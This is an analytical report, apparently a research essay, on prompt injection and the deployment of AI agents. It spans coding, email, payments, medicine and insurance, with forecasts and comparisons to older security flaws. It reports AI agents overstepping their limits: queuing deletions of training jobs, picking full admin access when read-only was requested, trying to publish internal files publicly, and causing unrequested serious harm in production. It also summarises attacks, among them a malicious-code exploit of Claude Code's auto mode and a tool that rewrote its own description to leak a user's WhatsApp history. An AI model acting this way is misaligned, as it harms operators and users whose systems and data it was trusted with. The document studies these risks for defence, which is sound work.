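The table gives the most consequential unapproved action for which there is reasonable public evidence.

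| Domain | Action without approval | Main limits | Does the agent read untrusted content? | High-stakes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and production systems | Commands that can destroy live systems or data | A classifier, and often human review before release | Yes, including bug reports, packages and web pages | Passed |
| Browsing and email | Sending messages and submitting forms | Confirmation or a classifier for some steps | Yes, constantly | Passed in some deployments |
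| Payments and trading | Purchases and, apparently, cryptocurrency trades | Account balances, spending caps and refunds | Usually | Near |
| Medicine | Prescribing acne treatments, after an initial trial stage | A short drug list and staged review | Mainly the patient's own answers | Near for routine drugs, distant for dangerous ones |
| Critical infrastructure | No well-documented case | Unclear | Unclear | Distant, on thin evidence |

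In software, Anthropic's own near misses show that agents already have high-stakes powers. One of its internal agents tried to shut down processes across a large computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Another was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. A third failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode stopped all three, and none involved an attacker. But in the cluster case, the agent was already issuing the destructive commands, and only a classifier stopped them.

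Outside the company, some agents with production access have misused it and done real damage. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting records from a live database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did. The rates across all sessions must be much lower, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

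Auto mode's classifier also makes mistakes. It let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible but depends on users knowing which changes are high-stakes.

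Auto mode, in which software replaces human approval of a coding agent's actions, has a better record against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 scenarios ten times each and never succeeded against three Claude models in this mode. In the equivalent mode of OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded.

Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older Claude model. None succeeded in 72 scenarios, but that can't rule out a failure rate of up to 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package that the agent runs by following a project's own instructions.

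Several large users have a person review agents' work before it is released. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Adobe does much the same with its pricing pages. This review protects the product, but it does not protect any passwords or private code the agent could read during the night, because an injected instruction could have made the agent send them out hours earlier.

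Human oversight is harder with email, because a stranger can decide when the agent runs. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that incoming emails and database changes often trigger business agents automatically, so there may be nobody watching when the untrusted text arrives. In Anthropic's study, agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The risk score reflects what the agents were doing at the time, but an agent that sends harmless reminders may be able to send a confidential contract with the same tool. For prompt injection, the worst thing the tool permits matters more than its normal use.

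A business agent that starts on its own, reads private files and can send messages to any address has therefore passed the threshold. It is unclear how many companies allow all three. A survey of the credentials that companies give their agents would be a better measure of this than figures about AI use. Some consumer products are stricter. For example, OpenAI's browser agent asks the user before it sends an email.

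Payments are a little further behind. Agents can now make purchases, but spending caps and refunds keep most of them low-stakes. Anthropic found a group of tool calls in which agents placed cryptocurrency trades for profit, with an autonomy score of 7.7, though it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. An owner can connect the same agent to an account holding $500 or $5 million, so a few traders have probably passed the high-stakes threshold already. For ordinary businesses, a clear sign of passing it would be accounting software that pays new suppliers by default without anyone's approval.

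Medicine has the best example of deliberate, gradual release. In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From patient 101 to patient 500, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician checks each one afterward. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* confirms that some patients have received prescriptions, but does not report whether the pilot has reached patient 101.

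The short drug list is the main limit on harm. A patient can lie to the system or try to inject instructions through their typed answers, but the most they can obtain is an unsuitable acne treatment. The staged review measures ordinary mistakes. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

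Those numbers are much weaker evidence of how the system would handle attackers, because most people who sign up for acne treatment are honest and have no reason to manipulate it. That hardly matters for an acne cream, but a regulator who wanted to add drugs that people abuse or resell, such as opioids, would need adversarial tests as well as a clean record with ordinary patients.

Utah is extending the approach drug by drug and task by task. Bruce reports that another company's AI could already renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists further pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Renewing a drug a doctor chose is safer than choosing a new one, but a wrong renewal can do more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream. Commercial pressure will also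 favour less review. Nolla's starting price of $4.99 a month can't pay for much of a physician's time.

There is so little evidence about critical infrastructure that "distant" is a guess. The AI Agent Index covers chat, browser and business agents, none of them designed to run a power grid or a water system. Anthropic's study included tool calls about moving reactive chemicals in laboratories and responding to fires, but some or all of them may have been simulations. The study also left out any group of actions performed by too few customers, so it would have missed a handful of utilities running agents on live equipment.

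If this assessment is wrong, it probably understates agents' access to infrastructure control systems, since operators have good reasons not to advertise such access. Agents are most likely to gain it through ordinary software maintenance. A power company that gives a coding agent credentials for its live control systems has given it high-stakes autonomy over infrastructure, even if the company thinks of it only as a programming tool.

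## Expert predictions and the history of similar security flaws

Experts who seem to disagree about whether prompt injection is solvable often have different standards in mind. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier said that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Both claims can be true because the first is about a guarantee and the second is about test results.

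The table sorts the main public statements by the standard that each speaker seems to have in mind.

| Speaker | Date | View | Standard | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2025 | Unlikely ever to be fully solved | Doubts a guarantee, aims for a tolerable loss | Sells a browser agent |
| David C, National Cyber Security Centre | December 2025 | Good chance that nobody will ever mitigate it as fully as SQL injection | Guarantee | Advises the public and sells nothing |
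| Ariel Fogel, OWASP contributor | June 2026 | Unsolved at the architectural level | Guarantee | Works for an AI security company |
| Schneier | July 2026 | Impossible in general, improving in specific cases | Guarantee, then tests | Has a reputation as a security critic |
| Anthropic staff | July and August 2026 | Nearly every known attack mitigated | Tests | Sell the agent and its safeguards |
| Willison | August 2026 | Hopes that it is solved but wants independent confirmation | Guarantee where damage is irreversible | Named the problem and has warned about it since 2022 |

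### Why the doubters doubt

OpenAI's statement carries some weight because it concerns a weakness in the company's own product. But OpenAI also benefits from low expectations, since customers who have been told that a full solution is unlikely have less reason to complain when an attack works. OpenAI wants people eventually to trust its browser agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Even such a colleague sometimes falls for a scam, so an agent could meet this goal without a guarantee against prompt injection.

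The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with online scams misleading, because scams exploit human inattention and trust, which training can reduce, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. This is a strong argument about who should pay for the damage but a weaker reason to expect a fix, since a technical flaw can be as hard to remove as a human one. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts took a similar view of the flaw's origin and described the risks as "a feature not a bug".

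Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if somebody without its special powers can trick it into using them. Programmers can usually fix this by making the program check whose authority it is acting on. David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the risk and the damage but can't remove the flaw. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

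Other doubters are more open to the possibility of a solution. Fogel advises relying on fast monitoring and containment until models and the software that runs them can enforce firm boundaries between sources of text, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He contributes to OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks and puts prompt injection first among those facing language model applications. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ye and colleagues, who studied role confusion, expect defence to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly.

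A reader of Schneier's blog disputed the word "impossible", pointing out that the paper behind the claim dealt with jailbreaks and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. The reader is right that the theory doesn't prove impossibility, since no theorem discussed earlier rules out every new architecture. The doubters' case is strongest for models of the current kind that must choose freely among powerful actions.

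### The optimists of summer 2026

The optimists' best evidence was Claude Opus 5. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other test scores. In August, after Anthropic published its results for auto mode, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, joked that the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The Decoder, which had criticised OpenAI in December, wrote in July that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection for browsers, but only with both of Anthropic's added layers of defence switched on.

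Those layers had improved quickly. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic used an attacker that combined techniques known to work. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with new ones. The old safeguards had barely helped, but within a year their successors stopped every attack in a browser test. The two tests used different attacks, so the results don't form a trend, but they help explain why Anthropic's staff were enthusiastic.

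The optimists' evidence comes from tests of one company's products. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* objects that a business inherits its resistance to prompt injection from its supplier and loses it when it switches to another model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat Opus 5 in 2.0% of scenarios, but Grok 4.5 in 60.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60.5%. In Anthropic's own later tests, a better-matched attacker broke all 40 coding scenarios, which is also evidence against calling the problem solved.

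### Whether the doubters have changed their minds

Willison has left the clearest record because he writes about the subject every few weeks. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, published in January 2026, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The name comes from the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after NASA had grown used to ignoring warning signs. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had argued that AI companies were making the same mistake by treating the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

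By June, Willison had softened his view. The developer Fernando Irarrázaval had invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison (2026) said this matched his impression that the leading companies' training was making attacks much harder. He still advised against any production system where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05%, but the attempts all had the same target, so they are weak evidence about any other assistant.

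In August, Willison said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about the disaster. Later that month, he reported that Rehberger had found a way to make Claude Code run malicious code in auto mode. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%, and in a few runs auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop the malicious program. Willison agreed with Rehberger that the only safe option was a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. He then accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed planted instructions. The attack is therefore better evidence of how well auto mode works as a safety barrier than of how well Claude resists injected text.

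So Willison now thinks attacks are less likely to work, but he hasn't changed his view of what an agent should be allowed to do. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the disaster he predicted hasn't clearly happened. The Binance theft is large enough to qualify, but nobody has established that prompt injection caused it.

OpenAI's actions are consistent with its December view that a complete solution is unlikely. In June 2026, it released Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that could carry private data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI states on its help page, which Willison quotes, that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of security, described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, for whom the protection is worth the loss of some functions. Neither OpenAI nor the National Cyber Security Centre appears to have withdrawn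 its statement since the summer results.

### Forecasts with numbers

Explicit probabilities are scarce. The forecasting site Metaculus appears to have no question on prompt injection. Manifold has one that comes close, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, where people bet play money on when a leading model that anyone can download will reliably resist both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

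To meet the standard for "reliably", a model must have been out for a while, no research paper may have shown how to break it, and people must generally agree that breaking it is hard. It doesn't have to be perfect, and the question's examples of software that meets this standard are Linux and the Chrome browser. The table below shows the probabilities in September 2025, when only seven people had traded. The last column shows the chance the prices imply for each year if nothing has qualified earlier.

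| Deadline | Probability | Implied chance in the preceding year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 22% | – |
| 1 January 2027 | 51% | 37% |
| 1 January 2028 | 57% | 12% |
| 1 January 2029 | 76% | 44% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% | 29% |

There is no obvious reason for progress to be likely in 2026, unlikely in 2027 and likely again in 2028, so the jumps probably reflect how few people were trading. The early prices also look much too high. Nothing seems to have qualified by January 2026, and a success in the next four weeks is very unlikely, given how often attackers still beat open-weight models in PromptArmor's tests. The market is also a poor guide to agents that run on a leading company's own servers, because a fix for those wouldn't count.

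An earlier market drew more traders but covered only jailbreaks. In 2024, Davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, publicly predicted that jailbreaks would be a solved problem by the end of the year, citing a paper on a new defence. Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024) required three respected experts to say that this had happened. In mid-December, with 95 traders, the price was 4%. A low price two weeks before the deadline doesn't show much foresight, but the episode shows how a promising new defence can mislead a well-informed person.

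A third Manifold question, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, stood at 21% in April 2026, again with seven traders. For a yes, the company must be worth more than $10 billion, and its own staff must have switched on the agent without intending any harm. An agent that deletes a database by mistake would count, so even a good forecast wouldn't show how likely damage from prompt injection is.

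Surveys of experts are no more helpful. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers at a machine learning conference what worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. The most popular answers were malicious code and stolen data, and only one researcher mentioned defences. Jagielski suggests that the others may have assumed no bulletproof solution would arrive in 2025, but people asked about the worst outcome have little reason to discuss defences.

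One participant, Yiming Zhang, guessed that damage would stay below $10 million by the end of 2025 because people wouldn't yet give agents broad enough access. No documented loss contradicts that. Another, Javier Rando, expected criminals to find more profitable attacks that took less effort, which fits the low level of serious attacks that Google later found on the web.

Even a larger survey would deserve some caution, because respondents may be overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who took part in both Jagielski's poll and the attacks on twelve defences described earlier, wrote the question that Manifold used. It was one of about 30 he put to readers in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). For the numerical questions, he asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. Carlini (2025) found the ranges so narrow that on one question at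 most half of the readers could be right, and found the same overconfidence throughout the survey.

### Five older flaws

Because there are so few forecasts, the history of similar problems may be a better guide. The five problems below differ from prompt injection in important ways, but each involves an attacker who supplies something that a system wrongly accepts.

| Problem | Identified | Principled fix | Recent prevalence | How people coped |
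|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1998 | Parameterised queries, which already existed | Rare on websites but still common in other software | Patches, and a decade of breaches |
| Memory-safety errors | 1972 | Safer programming languages, which already existed for most programs; from 2015 for fast low-level code | Around 70% of serious flaws at Microsoft and in Chrome in about 2020 | Patches, and hardware that makes errors harder to exploit |
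| Adversarial images | 2013 | None in general; proofs for small, precisely defined changes since about 2018 | Most image classifiers are vulnerable, but few known crimes exploit this | Extra sensors, human checks and a lack of motivated attackers |
| Phishing | Mid-1990s | Security keys for stolen passwords (2014); none for persuasion | The cybercrime most often reported to the FBI in 2024 | Filters, staff training and phone calls to confirm payments |
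| Card fraud | 1960s | Chips for counterfeit cards (mid-1990s); none for fraud in general | About $34 billion worldwide in 2023 | Spending limits, fraud detection and refunds |

**SQL injection** is the hopeful case because a complete fix existed from the start, though people were slow to use it. David C says that attacks peaked around 2010 and that better defaults have since made the flaw rare on websites. It remains common elsewhere. In March 2024, two American agencies complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw, after criminals exploited it in a file-transfer program to reach thousands of organisations. SQL injection ranked second in a 2025 list of dangerous software weaknesses.

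SQL injection resembles prompt injection mostly in how developers behaved. They connected databases to the web before they had learned to do it safely, and David C fears "a similar wave of breaches" from careless use of language models. The technical resemblance is weak, for reasons given earlier. The fixes also differ, because a website with parameterised queries can do everything it did before, while an agent under CaMeL's rules loses some abilities and failed to complete any open-ended tasks.

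**Memory-safety errors** happen when a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, which can let an attacker's data run as code. The 1972 Air Force study that described the reference monitor also described this flaw. Languages that prevent such errors are almost as old as programming, but they were too slow for operating systems and browsers. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, avoids most of that slowdown.

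Memory safety has since improved faster than the amount of old code would suggest. Google reported that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because programmers wrote new code in safer languages. Old code tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws each year, so Google didn't have to replace it all. Businesses could do something similar with agents by putting strict rules on each new one. But unlike a memory error, which is always a mistake, an injected request to send a file may be identical to one the user would have made.

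**Adversarial images** are the closest technical match to prompt injection. Researchers found in 2013 that changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a model misclassify it. In both cases, the flaw lies in what the model has learned, and the attacker can search for whatever input works. Nasr and colleagues note that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at top conferences, and that the same has happened in many other areas of machine learning security. By 2024, the best-defended models still misclassified about a quarter of the pictures under attack in a standard test.

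This record is strong evidence against expecting training alone to produce a guarantee, but language models may do better on tests than it suggests. One commenter on Manifold's jailbreak question thought in 2024 that language models were proving much easier to make robust than image classifiers, and later results for leading models partly support that view. Rules outside the model can also protect an agent, but they can't correct an image classifier's wrong label.

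OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to phishing. Engineers have nearly solved one part of phishing, the theft of logins through fake websites, with security keys. These small devices prove the user's identity only to the genuine website, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in 2017. But no device stops an employee from believing a false invoice, and fraud through deceptive business email cost victims in the United States alone about $2.8 billion in 2024, according to the FBI.

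The same division probably applies to agents, since a rule can forbid a payment but can't detect a believable lie about a permitted one. Agents are riskier than employees in one way, because copies of a model share its weaknesses, while an email that deceives one accountant may not deceive another.

**Card fraud** is an example of a tolerable loss. In 2023 it came to between six and seven cents per $100 spent. Since the 1970s, American law has limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and banks and shops cover the rest through the fees and prices they charge everyone. When American shops adopted chip cards, counterfeiting fell sharply and criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip offers no protection. Losses from a shopping agent with a spending cap could be covered in the same way, but the theft of secrets could not, because no bank can refund them.

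### Two delays

After each problem was discovered, a principled fix took time because nobody had yet found the right idea. Wide use of the fix then took more time because of cost, habit and old equipment. The figures below are approximate, and the table lists CaMeL, published in March 2025, as a fix for narrow tasks only.

| Problem | From discovery to fix | From fix to wide use |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | None | About 20 years on websites |
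| Memory-safety errors in low-level code | About 43 years | 11 years so far |
| Adversarial images | 13 years so far | – |
| Password phishing | About 20 years | 12 years so far |
| Counterfeit cards | About 30 years | About 20 years in the United States |
| Prompt injection, narrow tasks | About 3 years | 20 months so far |
| Prompt injection, open-ended tasks | 4 years so far | – |

Adversarial images have gone 13 years without a general fix. If prompt injection requires a better architecture, that may arrive much sooner, because AI systems now do a growing share of research. But faster research won't help an agent tell an honest claim from an identical false one that it can't check.

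The second delay should shrink too, though unevenly. AI agents can now translate a large program into a safer language in days or months, which might have taken a team of people years. They could add permission checks to old business software just as quickly. The switch to parameterised queries would have taken two years instead of twenty if AI had made it ten times as fast. Faster coding helps little where the delay comes from an argument over money. American shops and banks put off chip cards largely because new terminals were expensive, and most shops switched only after the card networks made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud.

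For prompt injection, the second delay depends mainly on who runs the model. Companies that host their own models can update every customer at once, which nobody could do for SQL injection, but other models will be updated later. Jagielski observes that the worst outcome is unlikely to come from the best-defended system, so one company's solution would do little to improve the worst case.

AI also speeds up adoption, so a fix that takes two years instead of twenty can still come too late if businesses give agents high-stakes powers within one year. Vulnerable databases took more than a decade to spread across the web, but Anthropic changed the default for most of its individual and team customers in one month.

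In all five older cases, people trusted the technology with important work before a principled fix was in wide use. Shops put customer records behind vulnerable websites, banks issued millions of cards that criminals could copy, and driverless taxis carry passengers although image recognition still has its flaw. A standard way to turn such a record into a probability, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case on each side. With no successes in five cases, the chance that the fix comes first next time is:

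(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 14%

That figure is rough and probably too low, because people remember the flaws that caused trouble and forget the ones that engineers fixed early. But as with earlier flaws, people have already trusted some coding agents with access to live systems before prompt injection has been solved.

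## What follows for deployment if no principled solution appears

If nobody finds a principled solution, organisations will have to decide how much loss from prompt injection they can accept for each use of an agent. The earlier formula multiplied attempts, success rate and loss. For an agent that reads a steady stream of material, it helps to split the number of attempts in two:

expected loss = items read × share poisoned × success rate × loss per success

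As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a large company's agents read a million emails, web pages and files a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection attempt, and 0.2% of those attempts work. The agents would encounter 100 attempts a day, and about one every five days would succeed, or 73 a year. The company would lose $3,650 a year if each success cost $50, and $73 million if each cost $1 million.

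### The number that attackers control

A developer who makes the model ten times harder to deceive cuts the 73 successes to about seven. If attackers then poison ten times as many items, the company is back at 73. Attackers may well manage that, because planting text takes little effort. Check Point Research's detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold in two months, and two such rises would multiply the attacks by 25.

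The poisoned share is also the least well measured of the four numbers. If it were 1%, close to the share of prompts that Check Point Research flagged in May, the company in the example would suffer 7,300 successful attacks a year.

The four numbers are also not independent. If a company raises an agent's spending cap tenfold and attackers respond by poisoning ten times as many items, the expected loss can rise a hundredfold.

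An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that 9,999 out of 10,000 successful attacks cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $100 million. A company with 73 successful attacks a year loses about $7,300 in an ordinary year, but its expected annual loss is about $737,000, because it suffers a disaster once every 137 years on average. It has a 93% chance of going ten years without one, and its accounts for that decade would show only the small losses. In a typical year, about seven of 1,000 such companies would have a disaster. A company therefore can't tell from its own losses whether its agents are safe, so somebody has to pool the records of many companies.

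### Withholding powers, or withholding strangers' text

The most dependable response is to withhold from an agent any power whose misuse would be intolerable, but the company then loses whatever the agent would have achieved with that power. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been speeding up anyway, and more changes don't always mean better software. But even a much smaller gain would be hard for a company to give up. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes corporate security chiefs struggling with this trade-off.

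Withholding powers from an agent fails when people bypass the restrictions. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks entirely.

An agent's powers also tend to grow unnoticed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on its decisions. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's minor tools can then alter contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal.

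A second response is to grant high-stakes powers only to agents that read nothing but trusted content. This lowers the share of content that is poisoned. If that share falls to one in a million, the company in the example can expect fewer than one successful attack a year. However, such an agent can't answer customers, browse the web or process a new supplier's invoice. Meta's Rule of Two involves a similar tradeoff.

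The weak point is deciding which text to trust. Even a company's own customer database contains whatever customers typed into the comment box. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which an add-on for AI agents seemed harmless when the user installed it but later changed its own description. The agent then sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a tool the user had already approved. So a company needs to consider who can change a text as well as where it is stored.

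### Human approval

The best available experiment suggests that human approval is a weak safeguard. Paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 requests. Reviewers like these would reduce the 73 successful attacks a year to 63, or to 69 when tired. Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would reduce them to eight. These figures are rough and probably too favourable to both the reviewers and the classifier, because an injected action can look much more routine than the commands in the study.

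Careful review is also expensive, so most companies would choose to spend ten seconds on each approval request rather than two minutes. If 1% of the million daily items lead to a request, the company has 10,000 requests a day. Reviewing them at ten seconds each takes 28 hours of work, or three to four full-time employees. At two minutes each, it takes 333 hours, or about 42 employees.

Approval works better when requests are rare and the reviewer can check something the attacker doesn't control. An accountant who phones a new supplier on an independently verified number can catch a false invoice that looks perfect on the screen. The six agencies recommend human approval before any high-impact action. They add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, since an attacker might persuade the agent that none is necessary.

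The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate importance. This helps only if the agents fail independently. If three agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying a poisoned item and fail independently, all three obey it about eight times in a billion. If they run on the same model and share its weaknesses, that rate could stay close to 0.2%.

Anthropic's combination of a classifier and human review has a similar weakness. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is sensible when the agent is merely stuck, but it also leaves the decision to the user, the weaker reviewer, in sessions where something may be wrong. A user who hasn't seen a request for hours may at least read it more carefully than one who has just answered dozens.

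### Accepting and insuring the loss

The fourth response is to pay for the losses, as banks and shops do with card fraud. Card fraud is insurable because it consists of many small losses that mostly happen separately, but agents that run on the same model may all fail at once.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If one planted text works on every client's agent, the clients all lose money in the same year, so the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer can stay in business by charging each client a little over $10,000 only if the losses are independent.

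Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains insurers' caution in much the same way. AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little loss history to price from. Lyons compares this with "silent cyber", the period about 20 years ago when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

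The new exclusions vary in breadth. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced one for general liability policies. Its definition of generative AI, given in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained model that can create text or code, including the models behind agents. But Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the exclusion is optional and that other policies may still cover AI losses. General liability insurance mostly covers injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation. Crime or cyber policies usually cover stolen money and data, so this exclusion probably removes little cover for the most common losses from prompt injection.

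Broader wording would remove much more cover. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters, so it benefits if they worry about this.

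Many cyber policies pay only after a defined event, such as unauthorised access. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) discusses losses caused by AI systems when nobody broke in. Prompt injection falls between a break-in and this kind of loss, because a criminal is involved but the agent uses access that the company gave it. Morgan Lewis thinks existing cover may still apply if the result is a recognised event, such as a data breach. It is less clear whether a payment to a fraudster would be covered.

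*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording for autonomous agents. Several insurers already sell AI policies, but the risks Rooprai and Saini list for them are poor performance, false output and copyright claims, not prompt injection. Standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

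Those limits are ample for a shopping agent's mistakes but far below the roughly $6.3 billion that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026. That sum is more than 40% of Rooprai and Saini's figure for the value of the global cyber insurance market in 2025. Insurance also cannot make leaked medical records private again.

### Why capped, reversible losses allow earlier release

Suppose each successful action by an agent earns its owner $1. If a failure costs $50, the agent is worth using as long as fewer than one action in 50 fails. About 150 actions in a row without a failure would show that with 95% confidence, and the trial could lose at most $7,500. If a failure costs $1 million, the failure rate must be below one in a million. Showing that with the same confidence takes about three million actions without a failure, and a single failure during the trial would cancel the gains from a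 million successes. If the size of the possible loss is unknown, no number of actions without a failure is enough to show that the agent is worth using.

This arithmetic assumes that attackers behave the same way during and after the trial, but they have good reason not to. Someone who finds an email that works on an agent with a $50 cap can save it until the owner raises the cap. A clean record at $50 therefore doesn't justify a cap of $1 million, and each large increase calls for new tests against adaptive attackers.

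Designers can give companies time to undo some actions that would otherwise be permanent. Software can hold payments to new suppliers for 24 hours, keep deleted files for a month, or delay outgoing email. These measures help only if the company notices the attack in time, and many attacks are designed to go unnoticed.

The table applies these points to each domain.

| Domain | Most workable response | What remains exposed |
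|---|---|---|
| Coding on a disposable copy | Accept the loss | Any secrets in the copy |
| Production systems | Withhold credentials and have a person review each release | Flaws that the reviewer misses |
| Email and research with private files | Restrict recipients and web requests, and ask before adding a new recipient | False statements in what the agent writes |
| Consumer shopping | Cap spending and insure the rest | Bad choices under the cap |
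| Business payments | Pay listed suppliers automatically and confirm new ones by phone | False invoices in a listed supplier's name |
| Trading | Cap the balance of the agent's account | The whole balance |
| Routine prescriptions | Use a short drug list and staged review | Unsuitable but mild treatments |
| Dangerous drugs and critical infrastructure | Withhold the power to act and let the agent only advise | Bad advice that a person accepts |

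The entry for infrastructure may already be out of date. The six agencies write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but they name no cases. If they are right, some operators would have to take away powers they have already given agents, which is harder than never granting them.

### Whether to wait for a guarantee

The best argument for waiting is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A company that waits too long loses some years of benefits, but if it releases an agent too early and the agent leaks a million patients' records, nothing can repair the damage. Many of the victims will have gained nothing from the agent and never agreed to the risk. Withdrawing the agent may be difficult, because by then other systems depend on it and the staff who used to do the work have left.

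The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, argued in a submission to the American standards agency NIST that the public and businesses will adopt agents more readily once the deeper security problems are dealt with.

Supporters of gradual release can answer that the guarantee may never come. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it took as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If nobody can permanently secure a model, a company that waits for a secure one will wait forever. This is a good argument against waiting for perfect models, but a weaker one against waiting for rules outside the model, which can already guarantee who gets paid.

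Delaying deployment also does harm. If an agent saves a company $2 million a year and causes $500,000 a year in expected injection losses, disasters included, waiting five years costs the company $7.5 million. In medicine, delay would also harm some patients who can't easily see a doctor. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, notes that many organisations have delayed or abandoned agents because there are no strong security standards for them. It adds that, according to NIST's AI centre, security concerns in US government agencies "hinder adoption today".

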